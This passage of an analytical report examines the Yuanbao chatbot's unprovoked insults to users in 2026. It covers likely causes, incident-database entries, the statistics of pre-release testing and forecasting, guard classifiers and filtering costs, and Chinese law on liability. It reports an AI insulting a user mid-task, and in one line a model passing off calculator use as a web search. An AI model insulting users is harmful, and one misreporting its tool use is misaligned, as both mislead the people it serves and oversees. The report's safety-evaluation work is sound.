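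Yuanbao's insults are closer in tone to Feiya's. Both assistants sounded like an exasperated acquaintance, scolding a user about the task at hand while including a little relevant content. If Yuanbao had a saved setting to play a sharp-tongued character, that would explain the tone, the repetition and why almost nobody else had the same experience. Tencent's statement that the insults were "unrelated to user operation" is evidence against this explanation, provided that whoever checked the logs also checked the account's settings.

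The three best-explained cases all involved text that somebody had supplied to a working system: Tay's hostile messages, the watch's web page and Grok's old instructions. It therefore makes sense to search Jianghan's context first. But three cases are a small sample, and it may be biased, because a bad line of text is much easier to find than a fault in training and a company may be more willing to publish it. xAI, for example, took care to say that its language model was not at fault.

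### How much Tencent disclosed

xAI's statement is the fullest of the six. It gives the start of the faulty update to the hour and the shutdown to the minute, prints the added instructions, identifies the lines responsible and describes the repair. xAI also reran the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, which is essentially the replay that would settle much of the Yuanbao case. It managed all this within four days of the first bad posts.

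Tencent's January comment gave no model, instructions or test results, so on the cause it was about as informative as Google's statement.

xAI did leave gaps. It gave no figures for how often each line produced abuse, and no outsider is reported to have checked the tests. But because the instructions are public, anyone with access to a Grok model can put them in front of it and look at the results, whereas Tencent's account contains nothing that outsiders could try.

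The two companies were also under different pressure. Grok had made many public posts about Hitler, while Yuanbao had been rude to one person in a private chat, so it was reasonable for Tencent to issue a shorter statement.

### How incident databases recorded the case

The AI Incident Database lists the January insults as incident 1382, with one news story attached, a Business Insider article filed as *Report 6883*. A program labeled the incident "exposure to toxic content", a category from a classification of AI risks developed at MIT, and marked the harm as unintentional. The label is reasonable, but the entry mistakenly lists RedNote among the AI systems allegedly involved. RedNote was only where Jianghan posted the screenshots.

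The OECD entry classes the event as an "incident", meaning that harm occurred, and lists the harm as psychological. It carries notices that its assessment is AI-generated and that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The harm classification is based on the insults themselves, and the assessment cites nothing about how Jianghan felt, so it doesn't establish that Jianghan suffered psychological harm.

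Neither database can show how often chatbots insult people, because both start from published reports. The AI Incident Database requires outside coverage for each new incident. People can submit "variants" (similar events with the same system and causes) without any coverage, but the Yuanbao entry shows no variants.

The number of reports on an incident is an even worse guide to its importance. The AI Incident Database has 28 reports on Tay and one on Yuanbao, mostly because English-language newspapers took more interest in Tay. The database also has 24 reports on a Chinese traffic camera that mistook a picture of a woman on the side of a bus for a jaywalker.

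The databases are inconsistent about what counts as one entry. The OECD's monitor has separate entries for Yuanbao's January and February insults, but a single entry for watches from three manufacturers. Comparing companies by number of entries would make Tencent look worse than the three watchmakers combined.

Suppose that a chatbot writes *N* replies, that a share *q* of them are insults, and that a share *r* of those insults reach the press and then a database. The expected number of entries is

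entries = N × q × r.

We can't work out *q* without knowing *r*, and nobody knows *r*. Take the earlier invented figures of 50 million users and 20 replies each per day, or 365 billion replies a year. Suppose that two insults became public in that year. If the press hears of one insult in 100, there were about 200 insults, or one in 1.8 billion replies. If it hears of one in 100,000, there were about 200,000, or one in 1.8 million.

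Mehdi's "handful" among a million Bing testers has the same weakness, because it compares the cases Microsoft had heard about with everyone who had access. A reliable estimate of how often Yuanbao insults users would require a large random sample of its replies, which only Tencent could draw.

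## Why did testing and filtering not stop the insults?

If Yuanbao's insults were as rare as Tencent implied, ordinary testing before release would almost certainly have missed them. An output filter would have had a better chance of catching them, because the replies contained plain abuse, but Tencent has not said whether Yuanbao had a filter for abusive language.

### How many test replies would it take?

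Suppose testers check *n* replies and find no insult. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100 million, they need about 300 million clean replies. The hypothetical service from earlier, which writes a billion replies a day, would produce that many in about seven hours, but testers would have to check them all.

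Published safety tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a common one, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score only shows that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a score should raise the odds that the tested model is a safer one, which fails half as often as a risky one. If the risky model fails 1% of the time, 520 clean replies multiply those odds by about 14. If it fails once in 100,000 replies, the same result raises them by less than 0.3%.

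### What the Chinese standard tests

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, two months before Jianghan's post. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), lists 31 risks in generated content and describes how to test for them. DeepSeek helped draft it, but Tencent is not listed as a drafter.

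The operator builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Staff ask the model at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions and judge the answers by hand. They also use keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools to check the answers to another random draw of at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

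Another test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

The questions target the listed risks and the test uses the model's raw output, before any filter, so the 90% threshold is stricter than it may seem. The test can catch a model that often produces banned content. But none of the 31 risks is rudeness to the user. The nearest are harm to someone's mental health and damage to someone's reputation or honour. Even if the examiners counted every insult as a failure, a model that insulted the user in 5% of its answers could pass.

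A perfect score wouldn't rule out insults either. If 2,000 answers contained no insult, then by the 3/n rule the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1.5 million insults in a billion replies. If the true rate was 1 in 100 million, the chance of seeing even one insult in the test was 1 in 50,000. The rule also assumes that the test replies are a random sample of what users receive, which isn't true of answers to a bank of exam questions.

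*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, and shows how much the result depends on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies, which counts as a failure only under the broadest of the paper's three definitions. Similarly, an operator that doesn't define rudeness as a failure won't record any failures when its chatbot is rude.

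### Failures that appear late in a conversation

The standard does not mention tests with several turns. A bank of single questions tests only the model's first reply in a new chat, so adding more questions won't reveal a fault that appears only after ten earlier messages. In the experiments described earlier, Gemma became distressed only after repeated rejections, so a single-question test would have missed the distress.

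Finding the right context matters more than running a bigger test. In the earlier invented example, ten users a day each got 20 replies that each had a 5% chance of being an insult, and nobody else was at risk. A tester sampling at random from a billion replies would need to check about 300 million to find an insult reliably. Starting from the context of one of those 200 risky replies, the tester would need to generate only about 60.

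Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. One red-teaming procedure might break 90% of risky models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once to break a model, that is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed test, assuming a risky model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one half as often. A procedure that breaks both kinds of model equally often provides no evidence. A tester would therefore learn little from ordering Yuanbao to swear, since most chatbots can be talked into it, and more from a long, polite coding session full of failed fixes.

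Testers should also run each conversation many times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found safety failures in about 5.5% of samples even at temperature 0, and concluded that one to three samples per prompt can't guarantee that a model won't fail.

### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI uses less computation to test replies late in a conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. That reply can follow twenty earlier turns, but the model has to write only one message. In early experiments, simulating several further turns did not improve the safety estimates.

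In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave in 20 ways, then measured the actual rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. OpenAI had predicted that the model would use a browser as a calculator and present this as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2.

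The method can't reliably measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion replies a day, a fault just below that limit would still produce about 5,000 bad ones. Only two cases became public, so Yuanbao's insults were probably rarer than that, and this kind of test would probably have missed them too.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method with public conversations. OpenAI's average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Researchers could run DeepSeek's downloadable models on the coding chats in such a collection and count the insults.

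### Forecasting from near misses

Even when a reply contains no insult, testers can work out how likely an insult was. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test query would produce a given bad output. They found that the highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises. If *Q(n)* is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then −ln *Q(n)* shrinks by roughly the same proportion with every tenfold increase in *n*.

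Suppose that testers take 1,000 real conversations and measure the probability, *Q*, that the next reply opens with "get lost". In this invented example, *Q* is above 10⁻⁹ in one conversation in 100 and above 10⁻⁷ in one in 1,000. Then −ln *Q* has fallen by 22%, from 20.7 to 16.1. If it falls by another 22% with each tenfold increase in the number of conversations, it will be about 7.6 for the worst conversation in a million. That conversation would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing the insult, so the testers would have found a problem without seeing a rude reply.

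Jones and colleagues mostly tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and actions such as seeking power, not rudeness. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time, but too low in about a third of cases. The forecasts depend on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual conversations can distort them. An insult can also begin in many ways, and testers would have to choose which openings to measure.

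Tencent may not have been looking for unprovoked insults. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop once the limit is low enough. But a person or program still has to recognise each new failure, and a test of a million replies will usually miss a fault that occurs once in 100 million.

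### Keyword lists and classifiers

An output filter checks every reply, so it doesn't depend on testers finding the fault in advance. The simplest kind compares the text with a list of banned words, which is fast and takes little computation but doesn't account for meaning.

Blocklists are a particular problem for a coding assistant. 滚, the probable "get lost" in Jianghan's screenshots, is also the first character of 滚动 ("scroll"), which appears constantly in discussions of web pages. SB, the abbreviation in the probable phrase SB需求, also occurs in "USB", and `sb` is a standard variable name among Java programmers. A list that blocked either string would also block many ordinary answers.

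A classifier is a model trained to judge text in context. Alibaba's Qwen team published one for Chinese and 118 other languages and dialects. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how it labels each reply safe, unsafe or controversial, under a policy that lists insults and offensive language as "Unethical Acts". Nothing suggests that Yuanbao uses this classifier, but it was available three months before the incident.

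The team trained it on 1.19 million examples, over a quarter of them in Chinese. Models rarely write unsafe replies after post-training, so the team used models without post-training to write many of the unsafe examples.

One version judges the finished reply. On four sets of Chinese replies it averaged an F1 score of about 87, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad, and recall is the share of bad replies that the filter flags. If both are 87%, the filter misses 13% of the bad replies, and 13% of its flags are wrong. The average slightly overstates the filter's performance, because it uses the better result from a strict and a loose setting on each set. The report gives no separate score for insults.

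Chatbots usually show a reply as they write it, so a filter that checks only finished replies acts too late unless the operator delays the text. Another version of Qwen3Guard labels each token as it appears and flags the reply when two tokens in a row look bad. Its F1 score for Chinese was about 85. In about 86% of 813 test replies, its first flag fell in the sentence that human readers had marked as the first bad one.

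A filter that reacts within the right sentence may still be too late for a two-word insult, since the user may already have read "get lost". Frequent checks also create more opportunities for error. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual scoring method, which counts a reply as unsafe if a streaming filter triggers at any point. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a clean reply of 300 tokens would have a 0.03% chance of being flagged.

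### A million false alarms for ten insults

Suppose that a chatbot writes 1 billion replies a day and ten of them are insults. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean replies will block

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000

good answers a day to catch at most ten bad ones. Even if it catches all ten, only about one flag in 100,000 is right. For half the flags to be right, the filter could make no more than one mistake in 100 million clean replies.

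Qwen3Guard's scores don't show how close it comes to this. The report describes the make-up of only one Chinese test set, which has 4,038 replies, half of them harmful. If precision and recall were both 87% on an evenly split set, the filter would wrongly flag 13% of the harmless replies. Harmless replies in such tests tend to be difficult cases, so the error rate on ordinary chat should be much lower, but the report doesn't measure it.

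A second check can reduce the number of clean replies blocked. For example, a small, fast filter might examine every reply, flagging 0.1% of clean ones and catching 95% of insults. A larger model might then examine only the flagged replies, confirming 95% of the insults and wrongly confirming 0.1% of the clean ones. Together they would block about 1,000 clean replies a day, instead of the million the small filter would block alone, and catch nine of the ten insults on average. The larger model would read only about a million of the billion daily replies, so even if it cost 100 times as much per reply, it would add only 10% to the cost of filtering.

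This arithmetic assumes that the second model rarely repeats the first one's mistakes, but both may wrongly flag a line of abuse in a novel or a translation exercise. If the second model wrongly flagged 10% of the clean replies sent to it, the system would still block 100,000 of them a day.

The operator can also have the chatbot try again instead of blocking the answer, so that a false alarm only causes a short delay for the user. This should work well against a random insult, because if the chance of one in a given context is 1%, a second attempt will be polite 99% of the time.

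The Qwen team tested a system like this. A streaming filter checked the output of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a buffer of 40 tokens. When the filter found a problem, the system deleted the text and steered the model towards a better answer, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, with an average wait of 70 extra tokens. Another model also rated the answers as better. With reasoning switched on, safe replies rose from 43.8% to 72%, with an average wait of 101 tokens. Ordinary users would wait much less on average, because the filter would rarely step in.

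### Why plain abuse might have passed

Tencent has not described Yuanbao's filter, so every explanation here is only a possibility.

Yuanbao may not have filtered its output for rudeness. The Chinese standard requires operators to screen what users type, but it specifies a keyword check on the model's own text only for models that run on the user's device. It describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which need only cover the 17 risks about socialist core values and discrimination. A company could follow these provisions and still have no list of everyday insults. The Star reports that, according to the post, Jianghan's prompts contained no prohibited language, so screening them would not have helped.

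Tencent might also have relaxed the filter for code, to avoid the problems with "scroll" and `sb`. Or a classifier might have rated the replies as borderline. "Can't you debug it yourself?" contains no swear word, and Qwen3Guard's middle label is for text whose offensiveness depends on the audience. An operator that used the loose setting would let such text through. This explanation fits SB需求 less well.

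Jianghan saw two insults, which suggests a gap in what the filter covered, though one case can't prove much. If the filter usually works and the public only hears about its failures, two misses in one chat should still be rare. If it caught 90% of insults, and each catch was independent, a user whose chat produced two insults would see exactly one of them 18% of the time and both only 1% of the time.

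The February insult may instead have got through because the words were part of a picture, where a filter on chat text would not detect them. To catch such text, the operator would have to check the written description before it reached the image generator, or use software that recognises text in the finished image.

### Training and monitoring the model

A guard model can also help to train the chatbot. The Qwen team had Qwen3-4B answer thousands of harmful requests and rewarded it according to the formula

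| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | h or −10, whichever is lower |
| Refusal | h or −5, whichever is lower |
| Anything else | h |

where *h* is another model's score for helpfulness. The share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 86.5%, and refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. With reasoning switched on, safety improved about as much, but the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 55.9 to 51.2. When the team rewarded safety alone, 99.7% of replies were safe, but the model refused 96.6% of requests. Most of the requests were harmful, so many of those refusals were reasonable, but such a model would be of little use to someone like Jianghan.

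This training can only discourage behaviour that appears during training. The team generated eight answers to each request and dropped the requests where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. If each answer has a one in 100 million chance of containing an insult, a set of eight will almost never include one. Even if the chance is 1%, only about 8% of sets will. Developers therefore need to train on conversations in which the model is fairly likely to go wrong, such as long coding sessions with repeated failures. That approach almost eliminated Gemma's strong distress in the experiments described earlier.

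Monitoring the model's internal activity takes little extra computation, because the computer already calculates that activity to write the reply. Some streaming filters use it, including SCM, which *NExT-Guard* uses for comparison. A persona vector for hostility could serve the same purpose. But any alarm on a billion replies has the same problem with false positives. Steering, such as the activation capping described earlier, doesn't block replies. Nobody seems to have tested monitoring or steering on unprovoked insults during coding.

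### Complaints and log searches

One complaint can tell the operator more than millions of tests that find no fault, because it shows a context in which the fault occurs. The standard requires services to offer a way to complain, set a time limit for handling complaints, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The most useful way to complain would be a "report" button under each reply, since it could send the whole conversation with the complaint. Jianghan complained on RedNote instead, and Tencent answered the next day.

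Operators can also search their logs for insults that nobody reported. This search can use a much more sensitive filter than a live chat can, because a false alarm gives a reviewer an extra reply to read instead of blocking a user's answer. With the two-stage filter above, staff would have about 1,000 flagged replies to read each day, about nine of them real insults, which is a manageable workload for a company of Tencent's size.

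Each insult found this way could become a test. The standard requires operators to update their question banks at least once a month and to repeat the safety assessment after important changes to the model. Tencent had six weeks between Jianghan's post and the obscene greeting, which was enough time to add the January conversation to its question bank. But that conversation was about coding, and a test based on it might not have caught the greeting, where the insult appeared in a picture.

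## Did the insults break Chinese law?

No Chinese court or regulator seems to have decided whether the insults were unlawful. The best argument that they were is that China's content rules make Tencent responsible for what Yuanbao writes. A lawsuit over Jianghan's reputation would probably fail, because nobody else saw the insults until Jianghan posted them.

### The rules in force in January

The main rules were the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A private chat with Yuanbao falls under them because the public can use the service, even if the public can't see the replies in that chat.

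| Article | What it provides | Bearing on the insults |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers must respect others' lawful rights, including reputation and portrait, and not endanger their physical or mental health | The nearest thing to a ban on insults |
| 9 | Providers have the legal responsibility of a producer of online content | Tencent can't treat a reply as somebody else's words |
| 14 | On discovering unlawful content, providers must stop it, remove it, correct the fault by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities | Applies only if the insults were unlawful |
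| 15 | Providers must offer an easy way to complain and answer complaints | Jianghan complained on RedNote instead |
| 18 | Users may complain to the authorities | Neither user is reported to have done so |
| 19 | During an inspection, providers must explain their training data and algorithms as required | Officials could demand the explanation that the public never got |
| 21 | Where no other law sets a penalty, officials may issue a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault, and in serious cases suspend the service | No fine of its own |

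Article 4 also bans content such as calls to overthrow the state, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information, but it doesn't list rudeness. The duty to respect others' rights is broader, and the Chinese word for "others", 他人, can mean anybody except the provider, including the user. But "get lost" would still have to endanger Jianghan's health or infringe a legal right, and it isn't obvious that it did either.

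Article 9 supports a stronger argument. China's general rules on online content, in force since 2020, forbid content producers to create material that insults or defames others and infringes their lawful rights. If a chatbot's operator has the responsibilities of a content producer, that ban arguably applies to Yuanbao's replies. The term that was probably 事逼 would be the clearest breach because it insults the user, whereas SB需求 insults the request.

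Even so, Article 14 mainly covers what a provider must do after discovering unlawful content. Tencent's promised "optimizations" resemble the correction that the article requires. The news reports don't mention Tencent telling the authorities, but it had no duty under Article 14 to do so if the insults were rude but not unlawful.

The deep synthesis provisions, older rules on synthetic content, set a lower threshold. They require providers to act on "undesirable" as well as illegal information, keep records and report it, according to a summary by Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), an article on AI companies' liability for harming reputations. Unprovoked abuse could well count as undesirable, so Tencent may have had to report the insults even if they were lawful.

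The labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, concern where text and pictures come from. Providers must add a visible label for users and a hidden one in a file's metadata, with details such as the provider's name or code, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. The rules don't require politeness, so an abusive answer with the correct labels complies with them.

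The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, the day before Jianghan's post. Its new provision on AI, which Cheng quotes, commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision, but doesn't set a rule about insults.

### No known action against Tencent

No regulator appears to have acted against Tencent over either the January or the February insult. The Cyberspace Administration was enforcing other AI rules at the time. On 25 November 2025 it announced action against a batch of apps that had failed to label AI content properly. According to Bird & Bird, the agency summoned the operators, ordered corrections and removed apps from stores.

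An inspector can easily prove that a label is missing by generating a picture and examining the file, but an insult that turns up once in millions of chats is much harder to reproduce. Officials can also question a company in private, so they may have asked Tencent about the insults without announcing it.

### The draft rules on human-like AI

On 27 December 2025, six days before Jianghan's post, the Cyberspace Administration released draft rules for AI that interacts with people in a human-like way (Xinhua, *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services*, 2025). The draft was open for comment until 25 January and had no legal force. It can't have been a response to the insults, though news stories in January mentioned the two together.

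Two clauses in the draft dealt with insulting output. One banned content that insults or defames others and infringes their lawful rights. The other banned harming users' dignity and mental health through means such as "verbal violence" and emotional manipulation. Li's January article mentioned the first, but the second fits Jianghan's case better because it protects the user.

The draft covered services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact with people emotionally. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) took this to include personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots, a description that fits Yuanbao. But two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun noted in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026), published two days after Jianghan's post, that the scope depended on "emotional interaction" and that this term might need further clarification.

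### What the final text changed

The final rules, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Article 8 keeps both bans, according to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Providers may not generate content that insults or defames others, or content that harms users' dignity and mental health, for example through verbal violence.

The draft's bans applied to both users and providers of these services, but the final bans apply only to providers. The final text added fines for cases where no other law or regulation sets a penalty. A provider that refuses to correct a fault, or whose breach is serious, can face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and an order to stop the service. If the breach endangers people's life or health and causes actual harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of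 2026 averaged about 200,000 yuan every 20 seconds, so the order to stop would be the more serious threat.

According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers will in practice need measures such as training data checks, output filtering and content moderation to comply with Article 8. The Chinese test standard in force in January had no category for rudeness to the user, but a service under the new rules would have a legal reason to add one.

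But the final text covers fewer services than the draft. The emotional interaction now has to be "continuing", and Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve such interaction.

### Do the new rules cover Yuanbao?

The rules took effect on 15 July, so they couldn't have applied to the insults in January and February. They almost certainly wouldn't apply to the same coding session today either. Fixing a double-click is a task for a work assistant, and two outbursts of abuse are not the emotional care, companionship or support that Article 2 gives as examples. The ban on verbal violence against users therefore wouldn't cover someone in Jianghan's position.

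Yuanbao as a whole is harder to classify. People had noticed the "emotional value" of its public replies, and some users presumably confide in it. The exclusion depends on what a service does, so the rules could cover the app when it comforts a lonely person every night but not when it fixes code.

In Huanqiu's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says human-like services differ from ordinary AI search and information services because they are proactive, personalised and emotional, and can build something like a personal relationship with the user. A general assistant can have some of these traits without being a companion. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the final text for leaving the central concept and the position of the regulated companies unclear. They would add a list of examples to the general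 definition and give direct and indirect providers different duties.

Alibaba and ByteDance dealt with the uncertainty by removing functions from their assistants, Qwen and Doubao. Both assistants had let people create agents, including tutors and companions, with their own names, personalities and ways of speaking. Alibaba scheduled Qwen's human-like agents to close on 10 July and its other agent services on 15 July. ByteDance also chose 15 July to close Doubao's agents, with old chats readable until 15 October, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post.

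Neither company closed its general assistant. They probably judged that invented characters were the main legal risk and that an ordinary assistant was either outside the rules or could comply with them. This commercial judgement is not a legal ruling, but it suggests how Tencent's competitors would classify a product like Yuanbao. The report mentions no change to Yuanbao.

### Can a private insult harm a reputation?

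Personality rights protect a person rather than property. China's Civil Code recognises rights to life, health, name, portrait, reputation and privacy, among others, and protects interests based on personal freedom and human dignity. Article 1024 forbids harming someone's reputation by insult or defamation. It defines reputation as society's assessment of a person's character, standing, ability and credit.

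Most disputes over insults therefore involve an audience. 许, 袁 and 吕 (2024) describe a quarrel in which one member of a gym in Quzhou called another "brain-damaged" and a "mad dog" in the members' WeChat group and posted similar abuse elsewhere online. The judge considered this an infringement of reputation, because other members might think worse of the target. The case ended without a judgment after the defendant deleted the posts and apologised.

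Cheng argues that a chatbot's false claim about someone must reach at least one other person to damage their reputation. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that an actor evaded taxes, the actor's reputation has suffered, but it normally hasn't if only the actor reads the answer. Some American scholars disagree, because a chatbot open to everyone could give the same false answer to the next person who asks. Cheng replies that answers vary with the wording of the request and with updates to the model, so a court shouldn't assume that anyone else will see the same one. Cheng would make an exception where others probably could obtain the answer, for instance because the person is famous.

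The American argument wouldn't help Jianghan much anyway. A false story about a named actor can reach other users and still be about that actor, but "get lost" was directed at whoever was typing. If another user received the same reply, it would insult that user, not Jianghan.

Jianghan made the insults public, but Cheng would not hold Tencent liable for that, since people who spread harmful output about themselves cause the harm intentionally. It is also doubtful that the insults harmed Jianghan's reputation. Most people who saw the screenshots probably thought worse of Yuanbao, not Jianghan, whom they knew only by a handle.

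A Beijing Internet Court case shows that it matters whether other people see an insult. Someone used AI to turn another person's WeChat profile photo into a cartoon with bare breasts, posted it in a group they both belonged to, and later sent the victim more such pictures privately. In Cheng's account, the court based its finding on reputation on the picture posted to the group. The court also found an infringement of portrait rights and ordered a public apology and compensation for emotional harm, as 费 (2026) reported for China National Radio in *知名人士频被恶搞玩梗*.

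### Dignity and consumer rights

An insult can offend someone's dignity even if nobody else sees it, so a claim based on dignity would suit Jianghan better. But the Civil Code allows compensation for emotional harm only when the harm is serious. Two rude replies from a program would probably not meet that standard, and the reports don't mention any lasting distress.

China's consumer protection law applies more directly. It forbids businesses to insult their customers and protects customers' dignity. If an employee had typed the replies, this rule would have been an obvious basis for a complaint. With a chatbot, a court would first have to decide whether the company had insulted anyone when no person chose the words. The court might also ask whether Jianghan was a consumer, since the code could have been for work.

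### Did Tencent speak, or only pass on words?

Under the Civil Code, a platform that carries other people's posts is generally not liable for them until it knows, or should know, that they are unlawful. If Tencent had that protection, a prompt response to Jianghan's complaint might be enough to avoid liability. Chinese scholars disagree about whether AI companies qualify. Xu Wei, whom Cheng cites, argues against treating AI companies as ordinary content providers, because they have less control over the words their systems produce.

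Cheng would deny developers the protection. The developer selects and labels the training data, designs the algorithms and trains the model, so it takes a real part in producing each answer. The AI can't be responsible, because it has no property and no legal personality. Cheng therefore treats the output as the company's own act. This argument is more convincing for Yuanbao's insults than for many false statements, because Jianghan hadn't asked for anything like the insults.

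### Proving fault

Even if a court treated the output as Tencent's own act, Tencent wouldn't automatically be liable. A claimant must prove intent or negligence to win damages. A court can order an infringement to stop without proof of fault or harm, but the insults had stopped by the time Jianghan could have gone to court.

Cheng proposes judging negligence in two steps. A company that breaches a legal duty meant to prevent harmful output is negligent. These duties require reasonable measures, not perfect results, so one bad reply doesn't prove a breach. If the company has met its duties, the court asks whether it could have prevented the output with the technology available at the time.

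A Hangzhou court used a similar standard in a copyright case. It considered the nature of the service, the state of the technology, the cost of safer designs, the available precautions and the effect of liability on the industry. A provider is not at fault if it took precautions that matched the technology of the time, or if a typical company in the industry would have struggled to spot the problem.

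The Hangzhou Internet Court also ruled on wrong chatbot output in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court dismissed the user's claim because the promise didn't bind the chatbot's company and a wrong answer alone didn't prove fault.

Other claimants have won in 2026, but against people who published AI text. In June the actress Yang Mi's representatives announced that a man had apologised and paid compensation for publishing false AI-written claims about her. The court held that a publisher must check such claims even if an AI wrote them, according to 猛犸新闻's *律师：AI造谣杨幂恋情已违法 侵权者不能甩锅AI* (2026). In August Sina carried a report that a Guangdong court had held a user liable for spreading AI-generated rumours about a company. These rulings don't help Jianghan, because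 the insults came directly from the chatbot and not from someone else's post.

A lawsuit against Doubao's operator is a closer comparison, because a user is suing the company. The user, Shi, says Doubao recommended a burial date for his mother and later indicated that it was inauspicious. A relative then had a serious traffic accident, and the family blamed the date. A lawyer quoted in ITBear's *因AI信息前后矛盾，男子起诉平台要求赔礼道歉* (2026) said Shi would have to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault directly caused the loss, which would be difficult. The September report gives no judgment.

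Jianghan would have less trouble proving causation, since the insult itself is the harm. The main dispute would be over fault. Tencent could argue that an error this rare was almost impossible to find in testing. Jianghan could answer that a classifier for abusive Chinese text had been publicly available for three months, and that plain abuse is easier for software to recognise than a false statement. A court would also want to know what filters Yuanbao had and what other companies used.

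### The February image

The man in Xi'an would have a better argument that Tencent was at fault. By February Tencent knew that Yuanbao could insult people without provocation, and it had promised to prevent a repeat. Cheng would even treat a company as acting intentionally if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that its model would produce defamatory statements. Tencent could reply that it had begun improvements, and that insults in a coding chat gave it little reason to expect an obscenity in a picture.

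No named lawyer appears to have published an opinion on the February case. The OECD entry also counts the image as a violation of the man's reputation, but names no lawyer, court or regulator as its source. Comments on other cases include arguments on both sides.

The reputation claim has the same weakness as Jianghan's, because apparently only the man saw the picture before he complained about it. The obscenity was literally about his mother, so he might count as the third person needed for an audience. But hardly anyone would take a stock swear phrase as a statement about her character.

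Portrait rights could matter more if the man supplied a photograph. The Beijing lawyer 李泽瑞, quoted by 费, notes that the Civil Code forbids infringing someone's portrait rights by vilifying or defacing their image or forging it with technology. 冯孟莉, a lawyer in Hubei, adds that courts ask whether ordinary people could recognise the person. Putting an obscenity across a recognisable photograph might count as vilifying or defacing the man's image even if nobody else saw it. But he had asked Yuanbao to make the image, so a court would have to decide whether permission to turn a photograph into a greeting also covered a result that nobody wanted.
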